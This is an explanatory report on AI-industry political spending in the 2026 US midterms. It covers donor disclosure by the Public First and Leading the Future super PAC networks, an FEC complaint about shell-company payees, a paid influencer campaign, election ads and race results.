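The earlier impression has lasted anyway. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) included Anthropic and OpenAI among donors who had together given over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates" who would advance their policies. By then, Anthropic had said twice that its money could not go to elections, and OpenAI had said it had given nothing to any super PAC.

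Perplexity, an AI search company, also has government contracts, and Transformer reported that it got around the ban by giving through "a technically separate entity". Leading the Future's first filing lists the gift as $100,000 from Perplex AI, but NOTUS reported that the group counted Perplexity itself among its main donors. Whether the gift was lawful depends on how separate the two companies are, which the filing doesn't show. The gift was much smaller than Anthropic's $40 million, but it went to a super PAC, to which Anthropic could not lawfully give.

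### Who supplied the $24.3 million?

According to Koltai's reading of FEC filings, Public First Action gave a total of $24.3 million to three groups: $1 million to the Public First super PAC, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values. Three more pages of Transformer's tracker, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *Public First* (2026), list the same amounts up to the end of September.

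If Anthropic's restriction held, other donors supplied all of the $24.3 million. Public First Action has not named any of them. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Carson has said that the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but he gave no names.

Money from donors other than Anthropic was probably enough to cover the grants. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that only $20 million of that sum had come from Anthropic, which leaves $60 million from everyone else. The $80 million is the group's own figure, and nobody can check it until the group files its tax return, which won't include the donors' names.

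Even if Public First Action kept to the restriction, Anthropic's money could still have affected elections, because money is interchangeable. Suppose the group has $60 million from other donors and intends to spend $20 million on polling and public education. Without Anthropic, it has $40 million left for everything else. If Anthropic pays for the polling and education, the group still has the full $60 million and can give more to super PACs without using any restricted money.

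The tax rules strengthen this effect. Under the 49 percent reading, a group that grants $24.3 million to super PACs must spend about $25.3 million on other things. Anthropic's $40 million alone would meet that requirement if it were spent on education as promised.

The gifts freed money for elections only to the extent that Public First Action would otherwise have paid for the same public education from other funds. An outsider would need the group's budget to judge that. Public education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. The group ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, tax law doesn't necessarily treat it as campaigning, so a donor's restriction on election spending might also allow it.

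### The share that traces to a named donor

A fair comparison of the networks excludes transfers between super PACs in the same network. The three Public First super PACs reported $34.1 million in receipts by the end of September 2026, but $4.35 million of that was transferred from the Public First super PAC to the other two. The same correction brings receipts for Leading the Future's network to about $75.9 million.

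| Super PAC money from outside the super PACs | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $75.9 million | $29.7 million |
| From a nonprofit with unnamed donors | None | $24.3 million |
| From other donors | $75.9 million | $5.4 million |
| Share that traces to a named donor | Nearly all | At most 18 percent |

The named donors to Public First's super PACs are mostly people who work in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Peter Lofgren, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $999,900 to the Public First super PAC, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000.

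Of the two networks, Leading the Future was far more open about its election money. The table leaves out the money that each nonprofit kept for its own work. Build American AI has disclosed no total, and the only gift to it on record came from Leading the Future, so the comparison doesn't show which network had more hidden money overall.

### Should a group that demands transparency name its donors?

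Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. In April, when the anonymous money it had sent to super PACs still totaled at least $5.5 million, Transformer argued that a group with this priority should not send such money to super PACs, which exist under a law meant to show voters who is trying to persuade them. Transformer's publisher takes money from AI safety donors, so it is not an obvious opponent of the group.

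Cohen, who gave to the super PAC openly to counteract the industry's political spending, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Groups of every kind in Washington do it, which is a reason not to single out Public First Action for blame. But that doesn't explain why the group needs the secrecy, when Leading the Future raised far more for its super PACs without it.

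Transformer raised a better objection to its own argument. Secrecy about an AI model could hide a danger to the public, perhaps a catastrophic one, whereas secrecy about donations hides who is influencing an election. A person can consistently think the first is far more urgent, and Public First Action was founded to reduce AI risk, not to reform campaign finance. This weakens the charge of hypocrisy, but the group still asks voters to trust it about its own funding while asking AI companies to let outsiders check their claims. It declined to comment on its donors as a matter of general policy.

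It could have argued that donors who work at AI companies might suffer for giving to a group their employers dislike. Courts have recognised this kind of privacy concern, but the super PACs' own reports weaken the argument. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 under her own name, and Todor Markov of Meta gave $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $50,000 to Defending Our Values.

### OpenAI and its president's money

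Leading the Future's critics make a different complaint about secrecy, alleging that OpenAI is the super PAC's hidden sponsor. The filing names Brockman and lists OpenAI as his employer. The critics accept that the Brockmans' gift is public, but they say that calling it personal lets OpenAI deny a part in the super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project accused the company of trying to put a "buffer" between itself and Leading the Future.

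OpenAI responded on 1 June, after complaints from its own staff, with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. It also said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* then published text messages from Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI. On 3 May, Leamer wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Leading the Future's two leaders and not with him. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked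 Josh Vlasto to help lead it. When asked, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that he had.

Both organisations denied the central claim. Leading the Future said neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders made every decision. OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement and that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

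Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose money could have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future. That would fit the denials about money, but it would not explain his remark that the funders have a say. His messages are good evidence that someone inside the network regarded OpenAI as a backer, but they only weakly support the claim that the company paid. Build American AI could largely settle the question of payment by publishing its donors' names.

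Anthropic benefits from the same distinction between a company and its executives. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.2 million in gifts to the Public First super PAC from Amodei and five colleagues. They may lawfully make these gifts, although their employer may not. Treating Brockman's gift as OpenAI's money would require treating theirs as Anthropic's.

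## May to November 2026: hidden payees, paid influencers and the midterm results

Think Big and American Mission, the super PACs that buy most of Leading the Future's advertising, disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC on 5 May 2026 accusing them of hiding whom they pay. It alleged that both had sent nearly all their money to newly created companies, which passed it on to the firms that did the work. The complaint concerns payees rather than donors, so it isn't about dark money in the strict sense. The FEC has not ruled on it.

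### The Delaware companies

By the end of April, Think Big had reported spending $6,715,802. Of that, $6,499,447, or 96.8 percent, went to a company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had reported spending $4,366,188, of which $4,123,003, or 94.4 percent, went to Summit Ridge Media Group. (Another passage of the complaint gives $4,152,882, a difference too small to matter.)

Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Summit Ridge's address is a mail centre in Reno, Nevada, and Lantern's is a private mailbox shop in nearby Sparks. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network. Summit Ridge's only other known customer was American Mission Florida, a state committee that gets all its money from Leading the Future and backed Byron Donalds for governor.

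The super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from these companies. Think Big paid Lantern for polling, research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages, print ads and several kinds of consulting. American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge included banking fees. A company a few weeks old rarely does all of this, so the center infers that more established firms did the work.

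Those firms may have wanted to stay unnamed. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that they feared criticism for helping to fight AI regulation. Political consultants also tend to work for one party, and politicians pressure those who help a network that supports both.

Lists of payees help outsiders enforce the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates, even though a hidden pollster matters less to most voters than a hidden donor. A consultant who works for both a super PAC and a campaign can pass plans between them, and a reporter can spot the overlap only if both name the consultant.

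### The arm's-length test

A super PAC must name its payees, but not always the subcontractors those payees hire. The FEC set this limit in a 1983 opinion that Walter Mondale's presidential campaign did not have to list the businesses its media firm hired. The commission relied on the facts that the firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, had negotiated its contract at arm's length (as an independent business looking after its own interests), and expected to have other clients.

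The FEC has required more detail where those facts were missing. In a case settled in 1998, an official in Texas congressman Steve Stockman's campaign had started the vendor and ran it from campaign headquarters. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, admitted paying a phone-bank firm through his media company because the phone-bank firm had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. His campaign settled in 2002. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign settled in 2017 after using a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support.

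The strongest part of the complaint against the AI super PACs is the two companies' apparent lack of other clients. The evidence on shared staff and arm's-length bargaining is circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center doesn't know who owns or runs either company, and infers a link to Leading the Future from the shared registration date, the similar addresses and the flow of money. Investigators in the earlier cases had an insider who worked on both sides or a candidate's confession. But the FEC needs only "reason to believe" that someone broke the law to open an investigation, and the evidence seems sufficient for that. An investigation could establish who owns the companies.

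Not every commissioner would agree. In 2022, three voted to dismiss a similar complaint against Donald Trump's former campaign committee. They argued that a committee must name a subcontractor only if the first company is a mere conduit to an intended recipient. On that reading, Lantern's lack of other clients would not be enough to require disclosure. They also argued that the existing rule was unclear, citing Campaign Legal Center's own 2021 request that the FEC widen it. The center calls their reading legally flawed and challenged the dismissal in court. All three commissioners have since left, but their successors may share their view.

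The sums have grown since May. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis of the networks' spending for The Intercept. According to the summary, more than $30 million had passed through the two companies by late October, including $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and $21.3 million through Lantern. The Lantern figure calls for some caution because it slightly exceeds Think Big's known receipts of about $20.5 million and is identical to Sledge's figure for what both networks spent on a single New York primary. A late transfer from Leading the Future could explain the excess, and the match may be a coincidence.

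Leading the Future has defended the arrangement as legal, though it did not respond to Sledge. The FEC could not act on the complaint before the election because it lacked a quorum. If it regains a quorum, the commission will have until late 2030 to seek civil penalties over the earliest payments, under a five-year limit.

Others besides Leading the Future also pay this way. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, and the campaign of Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas.

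### Influencers and recruited supporters

That same month, Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, faced an accusation about hidden sponsors. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that SM4, a marketing agency, was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's messages. An SM4 employee said the clients wanted influencers to mention China and explain why beating it mattered. In one sample script, the speaker had "just learned" that China might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4 invited her to join it.

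Passages from her article appear in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from one of the network's opponents. The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. A briefing document proposed adding left-leaning political commentators, business leaders and men who post about lifestyle. Two mothers who took part, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, told their audiences that America should keep building AI. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither said that Build American AI was behind them.

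The Tech Oversight Project calls these "undisclosed influencer ads", which is only partly accurate because viewers could tell that someone had paid, but not who. Naming OpenAI and Palantir in the press release's title also goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI denies giving the network anything, and the known link to Palantir, a data company, is $250,000 that American Mission received from a firm apparently controlled by Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder.

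Federal rules probably did not require the influencers to name their sponsor. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose payment when they endorse a product, but it has little authority over political advocacy. FEC rules require a "paid for by" notice on online ads by political committees and on other paid online ads that tell people how to vote. Build American AI is not a political committee, and its sample script named no candidate. The same gap applies to AI safety groups, such as ControlAI, that pay online creators to talk about AI risk.

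According to The Tech Oversight Project, a Republican operative answered WIRED's request for comment, which the group found telling because the campaign was aimed at the left. Its press release also cites research by the Midas Project, another critic, alleging that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site. Republican lobbyists allegedly ran the site and used AI bots posing as reporters to gather damaging material on watchdogs and safety advocates.

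Most of Build American AI's claimed supporters came through online ads. This is a milder concern, but a member of Congress could easily mistake a list built this way for a spontaneous movement.

### Ads that leave out AI

The super PACs' election ads often gave voters no reason to connect them with AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates and found that the ads "often do not mention AI at all". Her published examples come from Google's public archive of political ads, which identifies the committee behind each ad.

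Both networks also changed their politics to suit the audience. Leading the Future paid for a Think Big ad telling Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad promoting Chris Gober to Texas Republicans as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs did the same within Texas, where Defending Our Values backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy backed the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

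This is legal, but like Fairshake's 2024 ads, it hides the sponsor from ordinary viewers even when the donors are on file with the FEC.

The networks had good reason to avoid mentioning AI. Bot Mutiny reports that about three-quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Still, the networks' choice of messages suggests that their strategists expected little gain from talking about AI.

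### The fight over Alex Bores

The largest battle between the networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law regulating AI. By the end of April, Leading the Future's side had spent $2.4 million on ads against him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the final figure was more than $8.1 million and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

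Those amounts add up to about $23.1 million, but Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. If the Leading the Future figure is right, Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First. The $1.8 million gap could come from different cut-off dates or from counting an allied group. By either total, the safety side spent at least $5 million more than its opponents, and the race accounted for about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries.

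Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had kept a prominent opponent out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Having lost, he had an obvious reason to think so, but the attacks did make him, a state legislator, nationally known for regulating AI. Other politicians may also have learned from the attacks what to expect if they followed his example.

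Transformer reported in April that a government accountability group saw possible illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and DREAM NYC, a super PAC backing him.

### The general election

After the primaries, the networks spent much less. By 26 October, Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general election races and Public First $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny. Leading the Future's general election total eventually reached about $10 million, most of it in safe seats.

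Sledge found that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He also reported that 31 percent of Leading the Future's general election money had gone to competitive ones. The first figure appears to be lower because its total includes primary spending. Thirty-one percent of Leading the Future's $7.4 million in general election spending is $2.3 million, about 4 percent of everything the two networks had spent by then.

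Nearly all of Leading the Future's money for competitive races went to one Republican, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that the group spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. White published a day before Stan and may have missed some late spending.

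Her race-by-race account includes other contests in which the two networks took part:

| Race | Network and spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
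| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who used White's tracker. That is well above the roughly $62 million in the other figures for the two networks, probably because it includes other groups that White covers, such as Guardrails Alliance and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, which backed losing Republicans in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

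White also calculated that crypto and AI super PACs together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto super PACs spent more than $64 million of the losing total trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so the comparison is weak evidence about how AI super PACs performed.

### Win rates and influence

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by giving to candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

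Leading the Future's spending in safe seats would inflate its win rate in the same way. A cheap ad for a candidate who is certain to win doesn't change who goes to Congress. It may still earn the winner's goodwill when an AI bill comes up, but a win rate doesn't measure that.

Losses are hard to interpret too. Democrats did very well in November 2026, winning Senate seats even in Kansas and Texas, and most of the Republicans either AI network backed in close races lost. Graham might have lost by more without the ads, so her loss doesn't show what effect they had.

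Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The national swing makes that reading look self-serving. Public First's own candidate also lost in Alabama, and its biggest investment of the year had failed in June. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI that threatens their jobs. Voters gave his view some support on election night by rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, although this doesn't show whether the ads moved votes.

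Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That seems fair if the goal was to win close elections. But Leading the Future, like Fairshake, kept a reserve, which stood at just over $20 million after the election. A member of Congress deciding how to vote on an AI bill in 2027 may think less about Graham's defeat than about facing $8 million of attacks in a primary.

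### Proposals for reform

In its September case study, Campaign Legal Center called for an end to the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit on elections. This was its only proposal that would have stopped Leading the Future's donors from giving as much as they did. It would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Opponents also have a serious objection in principle, that officials who can cap political spending can use that power against their critics. Citizens United began with a film attacking Hillary Clinton, and at the first hearing a government lawyer conceded that the same logic could apply to a book.

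The center also wants stronger rules and better enforcement to keep outside spending independent of candidates. But advocacy groups and politicians have good reasons to talk. If the rules were too broad, a group that had discussed an AI bill with a senator might be afraid to run an ad about it.

Its call for more disclosure is more modest and has a firmer legal basis in Citizens United. The main objection is donor privacy. A law requiring disclosure of the original source of election money would reveal far more of the donors behind Public First's super PACs than of those behind Leading the Future, most of whom are already public.

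Such a law would probably not cover the influencer campaign, because the scripts were about China and AI rather than candidates. A law requiring sponsors of issue messages to identify themselves would be harder to defend in court. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. The influencer campaign was paid and national, unlike her leafleting, but it also concerned public issues rather than candidates.

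Hidden payees would be the easiest problem to fix, because the FEC could adopt the wider rule on subcontractors that Campaign Legal Center requested in 2021 with four votes and no new law. Committees could object that listing every printer and camera crew would be burdensome and expose small firms to harassment. The FEC could address much of that objection by requiring names only for subcontractors that receive large sums.
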